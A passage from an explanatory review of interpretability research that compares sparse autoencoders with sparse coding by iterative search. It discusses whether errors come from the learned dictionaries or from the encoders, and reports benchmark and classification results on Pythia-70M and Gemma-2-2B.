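To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAEs' dictionaries and replaced the encoders with FISTA. For most SAEs, the codes scored between 0.15 and 0.4 whether they came from the encoder or from FISTA, while sparse coding with its own dictionary scored between 0.75 and 0.95. They conclude that the dictionary is the main problem.

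Their results with 100 features are an exception. The TopK dictionary was nearly right, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true atoms (1 is a perfect match), and a search with this dictionary scored about 0.87 on the new combinations. But only about half the atoms the TopK encoder activated were correct, and its codes scored no more than 0.45 in the test with more data. If those runs are comparable, most of the error came from the encoder.

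The paper is also inconsistent about the other SAEs. The main text reports no meaningful improvement from replacing the encoder, but according to an appendix, the search consistently improved on the SAEs' codes, especially for new combinations. It still closed only part of the gap.

With 5,000 features, the dictionary was clearly the problem. The learned atoms had cosine similarities of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones, and on average fewer than one of the ten atoms that TopK activated was correct. Ordinary sparse coding did no better at finding the atoms, so this failure can't be due only to the SAE's encoder.

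The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs may not have been good examples of their types. In the smaller tests they activated about 90% of all units when only 10% of the features were present, so they had hardly learned sparse codes. They were trained with a sparsity penalty a thousandth of the one used in the search. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the penalty in the search, but that doesn't show what dictionary an SAE would have learned if trained with a stronger penalty.

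They also tested classification with activations from two language models, averaging the accuracy over eight sets of texts:

| Classifier input | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| SAE codes | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Sparse coding with FISTA | 92.4% | 95.8% |

On Gemma, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight sets of texts. Its lead over the raw activations was small for both models. The test didn't include new combinations of features, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text. Sparse coding again used its own dictionary, so the results don't separate the benefit of searching for codes from the benefit of better atoms.

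### Whether a lower objective means more faithful features

The usual argument for closing the amortization gap is that an exact code has a clear meaning, because it is the best explanation of the input under a stated objective, whereas an SAE's code depends on what its encoder happened to learn. Barin-Pacela and colleagues add that the encoder's errors are largest when features are correlated or hierarchical, as real features probably are. *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* argues that sharing one encoder across all inputs conflicts with finding the best code for each. It describes trade-offs among familiar defects of SAEs, such as features that split across several atoms and atoms that are never active.

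The code with the lowest energy can differ from the true one. Suppose a dictionary has the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and a model combines the first two with strengths 0.6 and 0.8. With $\lambda=0.1$, this true code has an energy of 0.14. The lowest-energy code uses only the third atom and has an energy of 0.095, so a perfect search would return the third feature and miss the two that the model used. The restricted isometry property rules out such cases, but nobody can check whether it holds for a language model's features, because they are unknown.

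*SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar problem in trained SAEs, using synthetic activations with known features. As the overlap between features increased, most SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. MP-SAE reconstructed them better, but its units matched the true features less closely. The paper concludes that the more powerful encoder used the overlap to improve its reconstructions without learning the features, and suggests that this may be why simple encoders are so hard to outperform.

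Mencattini and colleagues likewise argue that the dictionary that reconstructs best at a given sparsity can have atoms that mix several concepts. When training SAEs for image models, they also favored codes that fit those of neighboring image patches. This recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On a real image model, it made features more interpretable but reconstructions worse.

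Another objection is that a search may find features the language model doesn't use. Google DeepMind reports that researchers at Anthropic chose SAEs over more powerful dictionary learning methods for this reason, since a language model is unlikely to run an iterative search on its own activations. Smith thought the objection applied less to inference-time optimization, because its atoms still come from an SAE.

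This objection makes the encoder's filters important in their own right. An atom is the direction that a feature adds to the activations, while a filter is a direction along which a single unit can detect it. Like an SAE unit, a neuron in the model's next layer compares the activations with one filter and applies a nonlinearity, so it can't respond reliably to a feature that only a search can detect. Some of an SAE's false alarms may even be informative. A neuron that uses the atom (1, 0) as its filter, without correcting for (0.8, 0.6), will respond to both atoms. An SAE unit with the same filter will do the same, but an exact code would not show this overlap.

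O'Neill and colleagues reply that restricting the encoder to one linear map is too strict, because the activations result from many rounds of attention and other nonlinear computation. Later layers might also recover in several steps what a single neuron can't. An SAE's filters are trained to reconstruct activations, not to match the filters of the next layer, so they may detect features differently from the model.

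Older work on word vectors, lists of numbers that represent word meanings, doesn't clearly favor either sparse codes found by search or sparse autoencoders. Klindt and colleagues review a test in which people picked out the word that didn't belong in a group. Their accuracy was 57% for groups based on the original vectors and 71% for groups based on sparse codes found by search. A later sparse autoencoder with a fixed number of active units did better than those sparse codes on a similar test.

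SynthSAEBench offers some support for the view that good detection directions are enough. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Anthropic's AI model Claude raised an SAE's F1 score for detecting the benchmark's true features from 0.88 to 0.97, partly by building an encoder from a dictionary-learning algorithm published in 2010. Logistic regression trained on the true features also scored 0.97, with only one filter and one threshold per feature. This suggests that on this benchmark a single pass is nearly enough to tell which features are present, and that the original SAE scored lower mostly because it hadn't learned the right filters.
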